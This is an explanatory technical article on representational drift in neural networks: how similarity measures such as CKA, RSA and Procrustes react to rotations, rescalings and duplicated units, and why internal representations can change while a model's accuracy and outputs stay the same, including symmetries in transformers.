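# Representational drift with stable behaviour: when a model's internal similarity scores fall but its task accuracy holds

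## What are representational drift and stable behaviour, and how are they measured?

Representational drift is a change in a neural network's internal activity on the same inputs between an earlier and a later state. The term comes from neuroscience, where it usually describes neurons whose responses change while the experimental conditions stay the same. Machine-learning researchers apply it to networks that are trained further, compressed or replaced by a newer version.

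Drift is puzzling because behaviour can stay the same while it happens. Two versions of a network can get the same test score even though a measure of internal similarity puts them far apart. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes networks that learned tasks one after another with experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. The networks kept their performance on the early tasks, but the similarity between their earlier and later representations of those tasks fell as the number of tasks in between grew. Whether such a network "changed" depends on how one defines sameness in representations and in behaviour, and researchers have several definitions of each.

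### Layers, activations and versions

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers produced by the layer before it and transforms it into a new list. The last list is the output, such as a probability for each possible answer. The numbers in the lists between the input and the output are called activations, and each position in a list is a unit, or neuron. A layer's representation of an input is its whole list of activations for that input.

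To compare two versions of a model, researchers run a fixed set of $n$ inputs through one version and stack the resulting representations as the rows of a representation matrix $X$, which has one column per unit. They run the same inputs in the same order through the other version to get a matrix $Y$. A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes $X$ and $Y$ and returns one number. It doesn't use the network's weights or outputs.

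Researchers have to choose how to prepare the representations before they compute a similarity score. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give the example of convolutional networks, which process an image as a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Researchers can write each image as one long row, or give each grid position its own row, with only the channels as columns. Both are legitimate, but they produce different matrices and possibly different scores. Many measures also require centring, which means subtracting each column's mean over the inputs from that column. Centring removes any constant offset that one version adds to all its representations.

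A "version" may be a checkpoint saved during a training run, a compressed copy, a release retrained from scratch, or a fine-tuned copy, meaning a trained model that has been trained further on narrower data or with a new objective. A fine-tuned copy begins with the original's weights, so unit 17 of the copy started as unit 17 of the original. In a network trained from a new random start, unit 17 has no such link to the original's unit 17, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Much of the mathematics below deals with this lack of correspondence.

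Papers also define "drift" differently. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term only for changes in a task's representations that do not revert and that occur without any change in performance on the task. Under this definition, changes that accompany better or worse performance count as learning or forgetting. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) defines drift more loosely, as one minus a similarity score, so the term also applies to models whose accuracy collapses. The looser definition allows researchers to test whether a large drift predicts a loss of performance, which is impossible if drift by definition excludes changes in performance.

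### Four strengths of "the same behaviour"

The weakest claim of stable behaviour is that two versions of a model have equal accuracy. If $O$ and $O'$ are their outputs on a test and $q$ is a quality score such as accuracy, the difference is $|q(O) - q(O')|$. Klabunde and colleagues call this a "popular view" of functional similarity. It is easy to compute, but it reduces everything each version does on the test to one number.

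Requiring two versions of a model to give the same answer on every item is stricter than requiring equal accuracy. Disagreement is the share of test items on which the two versions give different answers, whether or not either answer is right. If their error rates are $e$ and $e'$, disagreement can lie anywhere between $|e - e'|$ and $e + e'$ (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). Two versions that each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly may therefore agree on every item or differ on as many as 200. Whether a given level of disagreement is high depends on the task. Klabunde and colleagues point out that 5 per cent may be low for a hard problem with many classes and high for an easy yes-or-no problem.

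One can also compare the output probabilities. A version that puts 51 per cent on the right answer and a version that puts 99 per cent on it give the same answer with very different confidence. A common measure here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(O,O') = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(O_i\,\|\,\bar O_i)+\mathrm{KL}(O'_i\,\|\,\bar O_i)\Big],$$

where $O_i$ and $O'_i$ are the two sets of probabilities for input $i$, $\bar O_i$ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The result is zero when the two versions give identical probabilities on every input. Nearly equal probabilities are a stronger condition than equal answers in most respects, but not in all. If the probability of the leading answer slips from 51 to 49 per cent in a two-way choice, the divergence hardly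 moves and the answer changes. Only exactly equal probabilities guarantee equal answers.

The strongest claim is that the two versions are the same function, meaning they give the same output for every possible input. No finite test can establish this. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on a given set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. Equivalence can be proved for some networks, such as the deep linear networks studied in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026). These have no nonlinear step between layers, so their layers multiply out to a single matrix. Two such networks with the same product matrix are the same function, even if their hidden layers differ.

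Most work on drift checks the weakest of these. The validation in *The Geometric Canary* uses downstream accuracy. The continual-learning experiments track performance on earlier tasks, though the paper notes that accuracy alone is a limited measure because training methods with comparable retention can differ substantially in how they reorganise their internal codes. Item-by-item disagreement is commonly measured in the wider literature on functional similarity, but a paper that reports "stable behaviour" alongside drift has usually shown only that one number stayed about the same. The phrase should be read that way unless the paper documents more.

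Outputs are simple to compare in one way, because each column has a fixed meaning, such as "cat" or "dog", so swapping two columns counts as a change. In hidden layers, such a swap usually should not count. Klabunde and colleagues use this difference to explain why measures built for hidden layers are unsuitable for outputs. A measure that ignores column order would rate a model that is certain of "cat" as equivalent to one that is certain of "dog".

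The same survey explains that if two models clearly differ in their outputs, and the final layer cannot account for the difference, their representations must differ at some earlier layer. But models with similar outputs may also have quite dissimilar representations. A high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs either, because the measure may ignore the kind of change that affects the next layer.

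### Comparing each input with itself

The most direct way to measure drift is to take each input's representation before and after, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x_i,y_i)=\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. The denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors, so the value depends only on their directions. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Averaging over inputs gives one score for the pair of versions. The scale is not linear in the angle, and Klabunde and colleagues note that a seemingly high 0.95 still corresponds to about 18 degrees.

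Per-example cosine makes sense only if each position in the hidden state stands for the same thing in both models. That is a fair starting assumption when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but not when the two were trained from different random starts, because raw cosine would then mostly reflect the arbitrary numbering of units. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) relies on the assumption to compare a base language model with a copy trained further by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and measures drift for each example directly from the raw hidden states. The measurement uses no task labels, so it registers reorganisation anywhere in the representation, not just along the direction that separates the study's two kinds of task, reasoning and factual recall.

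### Comparing the relations among inputs

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem earlier and in a harder form. To test a computer model of vision against brain recordings, they would have had to identify which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded neuron or patch of brain tissue. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way around this, which *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick". Researchers measure the distances between inputs within each system, then check whether inputs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other, so they don't have to compare activations across the two systems.

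Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, takes two steps. For each version one computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, for example the Euclidean distance $D_X(i,j)=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$. Then one writes each set of $n(n-1)/2$ values as a single long list and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(D_X(i,j),\,D_Y(i,j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

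A thousand inputs give 499,500 pairs, so people sample pairs from large collections. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares numerical representations of the same scientific articles, includes a check of this kind on 20,000 random pairs.

RSA is a family of measures that differ in which changes to a representation affect the score. With Euclidean distances, rotating all the points does not change the score, because every distance stays the same. If the distances are then compared by Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order, uniform scaling does not change the score either. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives this reasoning. The original proposal, however, computed the similarity of two inputs by Pearson correlation across units. This subtracts from each representation the mean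 of its own activations, and rotation changes that mean. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list RSA in its default form as sensitive to rotation. When a paper reports "RSA" without saying which distance it used, the reader cannot tell which changes the score ignores.

Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, starts from inner products. After centring, $XX^{\top}$ is a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns that holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in one version, and $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the score

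$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. At first sight the numerator has little to do with the two tables. But if one multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, the total is exactly $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$. The denominator divides by the sizes of the tables. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables of inner products, each read as one long vector, an interpretation that Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, also give. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two versions may have layers of different widths.

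Rotation and reflection have no effect because they multiply $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^{\top}=I$, so the new table, $XQQ^{\top}X^{\top}$, equals the old one, $XX^{\top}$. Renumbering the units is a special case of this. Uniform scaling also has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The plain formula tends to give scores that are too high when there are few inputs, so *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* and *The Geometric Canary* use corrected versions.

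Neighbourhood overlap keeps less information than either RSA or CKA. For each input $i$ one finds the set $N_X^k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first version and the set $N_Y^k(i)$ in the second, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X^k(i)\cap N_Y^k(i)|}{k}.$$

Some papers divide the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets, which gives the Jaccard similarity. This is easy to confuse with the overlap, but converting between them is simple. For example, an overlap of one half is a Jaccard similarity of one third. Neither score depends on distances to remote inputs or on the order of the neighbours within each set. The overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, so an overlap of 0.3 with 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs may look low but is about thirty times what unrelated representations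 would give.

The same idea can also yield a score for each input. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) introduces a pointwise measure related to CKA that, unlike raw cosine, is unaffected by rotation or uniform scaling. This measure is useful when the average hides a few inputs whose representations changed a great deal.

### Aligning first, then comparing

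Procrustes distance handles the matching problem by solving it. Among all rotations and reflections $Q$, one finds the one that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, and reports the mismatch that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. We can compute the right-hand expression with a single matrix decomposition, without searching over rotations.

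This form of the distance is sensitive to uniform scaling, so doubling every activation moves $Y$ away from $X$. Many papers remove this effect by first dividing each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm. *Geometric Stability* (2026) does so, obtains the best rotation from a singular value decomposition, and turns the remaining mismatch into a similarity between 0 and 1. Its formula reduces to $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$, the same expression that *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* uses. Two papers can therefore both report "Procrustes" when only one of them counts a change of overall scale as drift. Layers of different widths can be compared by adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix.

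Researchers can also combine alignment with cosine similarity by rotating one set of representations to match the other, then computing the cosine for each example. They have done this with word embeddings to track the meaning of words over time. Rotation no longer affects the resulting cosines.

### Why not disregard every linear map?

Before CKA, researchers usually compared neural networks with methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each version, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. A variant called SVCCA first drops the low-variance directions, and another, PWCCA, weights the correlations by importance. Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible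 linear map, meaning any combination of rotation, stretching and shearing that can be undone.

A good argument for this is that a measure shouldn't report a difference that the network can cancel. If the next layer is fully connected, its weights can be adjusted to cancel any such map, which keeps the network's output exactly the same.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons against using similarity measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. First, they proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank. Roughly, a suitable linear map can move $n$ points in a space of at least $n$ dimensions into any other arrangement, so the measure cannot tell arrangements apart. For a layer 4,096 units wide, the score carries no information unless there are more than 4,096 inputs. Second,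 gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so stretching a representation changes what the network learns next, while rotating it does not. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers across differently initialised networks where the CCA-based measures failed.

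*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales units separately, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour. The two positions are partly compatible, because the next layer can undo a stretch if its weights are adjusted to match, but otherwise the outputs change. CCA compares layers by what a next layer could compute from them with suitable weights, whereas CKA and Procrustes stay closer to the geometry that the existing next layer receives.

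### Four points, moved twice

For example, a layer with two units might represent four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Each unit's values already average to zero across the inputs.

Rotating the square by 90 degrees moves (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The inner product of old and new is 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0, and the other three corners also give zero. Per-example cosine is therefore 0, meaning that each representation is orthogonal to its old one. For CKA, the original matrix has $X^{\top}X=4I$, with a Frobenius norm of $4\sqrt2$, and the rotated matrix has the same. The numerator $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ is 32 and the denominator is $4\sqrt2\cdot4\sqrt2=32$, so CKA is 1, its maximum.

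Stretching the first axis of the original square tenfold moves (1, 1) to (10, 1). The numerator of CKA is then $40^2+4^2=1616$ and the denominator is $4\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\approx2263$, so CKA is 0.71. Each per-example cosine is $11/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{101})$, or 0.77. The rotation lowers cosine far more than the stretch does, but only the stretch lowers CKA.

The table lists the transformations that leave each measure unchanged and the value each measure gives for the two moves. RSA here uses Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation, and neighbourhood overlap uses cosine similarity with $k=2$. No change corresponds to 0 in the two rows marked "distance" and to 1 in all the others.

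| Measure | Ignores rotation and reflection? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Square rotated 90° | One axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, $\lVert X-Y\rVert_F$ | no | no | no | 4 | 18 |
| Per-example cosine | no | yes | no | 0 | 0.77 |
| Procrustes distance, not normalised | yes | no | no | 0 | 18 |
| Procrustes similarity, normalised | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.77 |
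| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.71 |
| RSA | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.87 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Neighbourhood overlap is 1 for the stretch because each corner in this arrangement happens to keep the same two nearest neighbours. In other arrangements, stretching can change the overlap. Small choices within a measure also affect the score. Replacing Spearman's correlation in the RSA row with Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks, lowers the score for the stretch from 0.87 to 0.50.

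Equal changes in a score also don't correspond to equal changes in the representation. Stretching the axis a hundredfold instead of tenfold lowers linear CKA only from 0.714 to 0.707, but raises the unnormalised Procrustes distance from 18 to 198. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt explain in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that when two representations differ only in how far they extend along the same axes, Procrustes distance depends on the differences between those extents, while CKA depends on products of their squares. Once one axis dominates the squares, lengthening it further barely changes CKA.

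How far a representation has moved therefore depends on the measure, and choosing a measure means deciding which changes to ignore. Lu and colleagues suggest CKA for comparisons across architectures and tasks, CCA for closely related spaces, and nearest-neighbour measures where local structure is of interest. For drift, the choice also depends on what will read the activations afterwards. A tool that relies on fixed coordinates is affected by the rotation that CKA ignores, whereas a search for similar items may be unaffected by both the rotation and the stretch. The measures in the table also don't show whether the network's outputs changed. The stretched version gives exactly the same outputs as before if the next layer divides its weights on the first axis by ten, but may give different ones if that layer is unchanged.

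## Why can representations change when outputs do not?

A hidden layer affects a network's output only through the weights that follow it. If its activations change, a matching change in those weights can cancel the effect exactly. For example, if one axis of the activations is stretched by some factor, dividing the next layer's weights for that axis by the same factor keeps the output the same. A weight change that alters hidden representations but leaves every output the same is a function-preserving transformation. Networks allow many of these, and some lower linear CKA while others leave it unchanged.

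### Changes that cancel

The simplest way to change a representation without changing the outputs is to renumber a layer's units. Swapping units 3 and 8 along with their incoming weights, and swapping the matching weights in the next layer, leaves every output unchanged. This works for any activation function that acts on each unit separately.

Rescaling works with a narrower set of activation functions, including ReLU. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $\max(0,az)=a\max(0,z)$ for any positive $a$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $a$ therefore multiplies its activation by $a$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ restores the output.

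When no nonlinearity separates two layers, the representation matrix $X$ passed between them can change to $XM$, for any invertible matrix $M$, without changing the output. This works if the next layer's weights change from $V$ to $M^{-1}V$, since $(XM)(M^{-1}V)=XV$. A nonlinearity usually prevents this, because applying it to $XM$ is not the same as applying it to $X$ and then multiplying by $M$.

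The number of units can also change. A new unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights has activations that count in any comparison of representations, but it does not affect the output. Copying an existing unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the two also leaves the output unchanged.

Finally, a layer can carry activity along directions that the next layer's weights map to zero, so this activity can change without affecting the next layer's output. If 3,072 units feed 768 outputs, there are at least 2,304 such directions, although a nonlinear layer can't produce every pattern of activity along them. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) connects this freedom to drift in the brain. It describes a model in which single neurons' responses to places change dramatically while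 the similarities between the population's responses to different places stay nearly constant. Such drift would lower per-example cosine but leave RSA high.

To see what CKA registers, it helps to split its table of inner products into one contribution per unit. If $c_j$ is the centred column of activations of unit $j$ across the inputs, then

$$XX^{\top}=\sum_j c_j c_j^{\top}.$$

Permuting units only reorders this sum, and flipping a unit's sign leaves it unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. A rotation mixes the units but preserves the total. Rescaling unit $j$ by a factor $a$ multiplies its term by $a^2$, replacing it with $k$ identical copies multiplies the term by $k$, and adding a unit adds a term. These last three changes generally lower CKA unless they multiply the whole sum by one factor, as when every unit gets the same number of copies.

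Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use this decomposition for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a long list of function-preserving transformations affect representations in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or scaling features. In one example, they train small ReLU networks to solve XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six solutions with two hidden units each. These solutions fell into two families, and the similarity tables of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a unit from the other with zero outgoing weight, and duplicated and scaled up that unit. The network's similarity table came to resemble the other family's, although its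 function had not changed.

They also show that the range of similarity scores available to a fixed function grows with the number of hidden units. If the probe inputs are few relative to their dimension, the correlation with any reference table can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. The proof guarantees this for networks with at least $P(P-1)/2-1$ hidden units beyond the minimum, where $P$ is the number of probe inputs. For 1,000 inputs that is about half a million extra units, so the full range is mathematically possible but does not describe ordinary networks.

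### One unit in a hundred

A large drop in CKA doesn't require extra units. Take a ReLU layer with 100 units whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Multiply one unit by $a$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$, so that every output stays identical. Up to a common factor, $X^{\top}X$ is the identity matrix, $Y^{\top}Y$ has $a^2$ in one diagonal position and 1 in the other 99, and $Y^{\top}X$ has $a$ in that position and 1 in the others. The formula for linear CKA then gives

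$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{a^2+99}{10\sqrt{a^4+99}}.$$

The score is 0.96 for $a=2$, 0.80 for $a=3$, 0.20 for $a=10$ and 0.10 for $a=100$, and it tends to $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ as $a$ grows. At $a=10$ the enlarged unit has about half of the layer's total variance, but CKA compares squared variances, to which this unit contributes 10,000 and all the others together contribute 99. The score is therefore close to the score for comparing the original layer with a single unit.

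Shrinking a unit has almost no effect on CKA. Even silencing it would lower CKA only to 0.995, although that would remove a feature the output may depend on. The effect of enlarging the unit depends on the measure. At $a=10$ the normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.77, while mean CCA is 1 for every positive $a$.

Making 100 copies of one unit has the same effect on CKA as multiplying it by 10, because both multiply its term in the sum by 100. In wider layers, the score has a lower limit, but a larger multiplier is needed to approach it. With 4,096 units the limit is $1/64$, about 0.016, but multiplying one unit by 10 only lowers the score to 0.55. Real layers have correlated units of unequal variance, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions for a particular model.

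### Which of these hold in transformers?

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention layers move information between tokens through several parallel heads, while feed-forward layers process each token separately through a wide hidden layer.

The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can always be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the layer's output. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that a general rotation fails because its matrix would have to pass through the activation function, which only a permutation can do. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) find that ReLU allows more changes than GELU, a smooth alternative common in language models. With ReLU,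 one unit can also be replaced by several weighted copies. Rescaling a unit does not exactly preserve the output with GELU, but adding a unit with zero outgoing weight or making unscaled copies does so with any activation function. In gated feed-forward layers, which multiply the activation by a second, purely linear projection, rescaling that projection can also preserve the output exactly.

Inside an attention head, the value vectors pass linearly into the output weights, so multiplying the values by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse leaves the head's contribution to the residual stream unchanged. CKA computed on the values can still fall. Queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, affect the result only through their inner products, and these stay the same if the queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the keys by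 its inverse transpose. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes both cases. Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This limits which changes to the queries and keys leave the result unchanged, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations that still do so are separate ones within two-dimensional planes.

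The residual stream allows far fewer of these changes. Many language models normalise it with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size. *ARO* (2026) points out that this operation commutes with rotation, so the transformer's function stays the same if all the weight matrices that read from or write to the stream are rotated together. But RMSNorm normally also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this leaves only permutations and sign flips, unless the gains are first moved into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean across coordinates, allows permutations and one sign flip of the whole stream.

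Sweeney tested these limits on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Random permitted relabellings changed the models' output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping coordinate signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by more than 100.

| Transformation | Linear CKA | Where it is exact in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Permute units | ignores it | feed-forward units, attention heads, residual stream |
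| Flip signs of single coordinates | ignores it | residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Rotate the representation | ignores it | residual stream once the gains are in neighbouring weights; values within a head |
| Rescale some units | falls | feed-forward layers with ReLU; the linear part of gated layers |
| Insert an invertible matrix that is not a rotation or uniform scaling | usually falls | values within a head; queries and keys, less so with rotary encodings |
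| Add units with zero outgoing weight | usually falls | feed-forward layers |
| Duplicate some units | usually falls | feed-forward layers |
| Change activity that the next layer does not read | usually falls | feed-forward layers, as far as the nonlinearity permits |

CKA ignores all the exact symmetries of the residual stream in this table. A low CKA between two residual streams therefore strongly suggests another cause, such as activity that later layers barely use or a real difference in function. It doesn't prove this, because Sweeney doesn't claim to have found every way two transformers can compute the same function. For a feed-forward layer's hidden units, rescaling or duplication alone could explain a low score.

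### All the solutions of a linear network

The transformations above give examples of networks that compute the same function in different ways. To find out how much such networks can differ, one needs every solution to a task, which is infeasible to find for most networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe obtained the full set for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025).

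A two-layer linear network turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation $W_1x$ and an output $W_2W_1x$. The solution manifold is the set of all pairs $(W_1,W_2)$ that reach the lowest possible error on the training data. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, the training data might require $W_2W_1=6$. The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (600, 0.01) all satisfy this, and the network's weights can move continuously from one pair to another without changing its output.

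The paper groups solutions on the manifold into classes by what they minimise besides the training error. The classes overlap because each adds a condition to the general class of solutions.

| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Table of hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | size of the product $W_2W_1$ | almost arbitrary |
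| Minimum representation-norm solutions | size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | unique |

"Size" here means the squared Frobenius norm. In the small example, the product is 6 for every pair of weights, so minimising its size does not determine the hidden layer. Minimising $W_1^2+W_2^2$ determines it up to sign, because the sum is smallest when both weights have absolute value $\sqrt6$.

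In the general case, let $USV^{\top}$ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. If we leave aside input directions that don't matter for the task, the input weights are $W_1=Q\sqrt S\,V^{\top}$, and the inner product of two hidden representations is

$$h_i\cdot h_j = x_i^{\top}V\sqrt S\,Q^{\top}Q\,\sqrt S\,V^{\top}x_j.$$

In the general and least-squares classes, $Q$ can be any matrix with independent columns, so $Q^{\top}Q$ can stretch and mix the task's directions almost arbitrarily. Irrelevant input directions add more freedom. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy, by choosing a solution whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. For minimum weight-norm solutions, $Q$ must have perpendicular columns of length one, so $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity and drops out of the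 formula. The training data alone then fix the similarities, although the activations can still rotate. The same is true of minimum representation-norm solutions, but their similarities are generally different. Two networks that compute the same function, one from each minimum-norm class, can therefore have an RSA score below 1.

Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks along the manifold, in which the weights and hidden representations kept changing while the outputs stayed fixed. A linear decoder fitted to the representations at the start of a walk soon performed badly because it did not change with them. The network's own readout, $W_2$, kept working because it changed along with $W_1$. A rotation of the representations is enough to break a fixed decoder even when CKA stays at 1, and probes on deployed models can fail in the same way.

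To see whether a nonlinear network has the same freedom, the researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then optimised the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, looked like two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. The predicted probabilities could still change, as could the predictions for new images. In a separate test, they used only transformations that keep the output exactly the same for every input. After these too, the similarity table could fail to show the structure of the task.

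### Why do trained networks often look alike?

Kornblith and colleagues could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts. This is surprising if networks that compute the same function can have nearly any similarity table, so something other than the function must limit which tables occur. Braun and colleagues tested three candidates in the linear network by calculating how each affects the expected error.

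Noise in the inputs contributes an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, which depends only on the product of the weights. Robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares class, where hidden similarities are almost arbitrary. Minimising error on a second dataset also constrains only the product $W_2W_1$, which many different hidden layers can produce. A network that generalises well therefore need not have hidden similarities that reflect the task.

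With noise in the weights, by contrast, the error it adds grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of $W_2$, provided noise levels are scaled to the size of the data and the output. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise that sum. In the layer with 100 units, if one unit's activation is 100 times larger and its outgoing weights are 100 times smaller, a small error in one of those weights has 100 times the effect on the output. Solutions that are robust to parameter noise avoid this kind of imbalance, so their similarities reflect the task.

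Experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST, from eight random starts, mostly agreed. Without noise, none of the exact transformations increased the test error. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks with rescaled units, duplicated units or units without outgoing weights got worse faster than the originals. Duplication did less damage than the others because the noise partly averaged out across the copies. Input noise hurt only networks with first-layer weights changed along input directions absent from the training data.

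This explains the resemblance only if training favours solutions that are robust in this way. Braun and colleagues don't model how networks learn, but they cite evidence that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and they note that regularisation can penalise large weights directly. On this account, two networks resemble each other because they compute the same function and because training favoured small weights in both. Training one of them to favour a different kind of solution could reduce their similarity without changing its accuracy.

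Theiss and colleagues found a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes the unnecessary features and weights each remaining feature according to its contribution to the output. The similarity table is then unique and stays the same when the network gets wider. All six XOR solutions meet the conditions. However, the proof covers only solutions connected by the catalogued transformations, and it doesn't cover changes that compensate for each other across several layers.

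Some exact transformations change a transformer's representations but not its outputs, so this freedom exists in large models too. The four classes don't fully describe it there, because a language model has dozens of layers and normalisation steps, and its training usually stops before the error reaches a minimum. The theory shows that a low CKA is compatible with an unchanged function, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such cases or how much of a measured drop comes from them.

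### When does alignment return?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give both an extreme case of disagreement and conditions under which agreement comes back. In the extreme case, two networks compute the same function from two uncorrelated features. Network A has $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, and network B has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Each network splits the outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs match exactly. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is

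$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

This is 0.20 for $M=10$ and 0.02 for $M=100$, and it tends to zero as $M$ grows. The score in the 100-unit example stopped at 0.1 because one version still weighted every feature equally, whereas here each network gives more weight to the feature that the other gives less. An invertible linear map still converts either hidden layer into the other, so the low score reflects how many copies of each feature the networks have, not what information they contain.

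The main theorems concern networks without such redundancy. A layer is minimal, roughly, if none of its units duplicates what others compute. Suppose two minimal networks use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and a linear map can convert their final layers into each other. Then their earlier layers match unit by unit, apart from the order of the units and, for ReLU, their scale. The result can fail only for a set of weights with zero volume, but Yamins and Nayebi leave open the possibility that training favours those weights.

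Another theorem relates the share of matching units to the difficulty of the task. It applies when linear maps convert two networks' representations into each other exactly at two neighbouring layers, and the task uses the units' nonlinearities. If solving the task to a given error requires at least $m$ nonlinear units in a layer of width $d$, at least a share $m/d$ of the units must match. For example, if a task needs at least 80 nonlinear units in a layer of 100, at least 80 must match. Approximate versions of the theorem cover networks that are only nearly equivalent.

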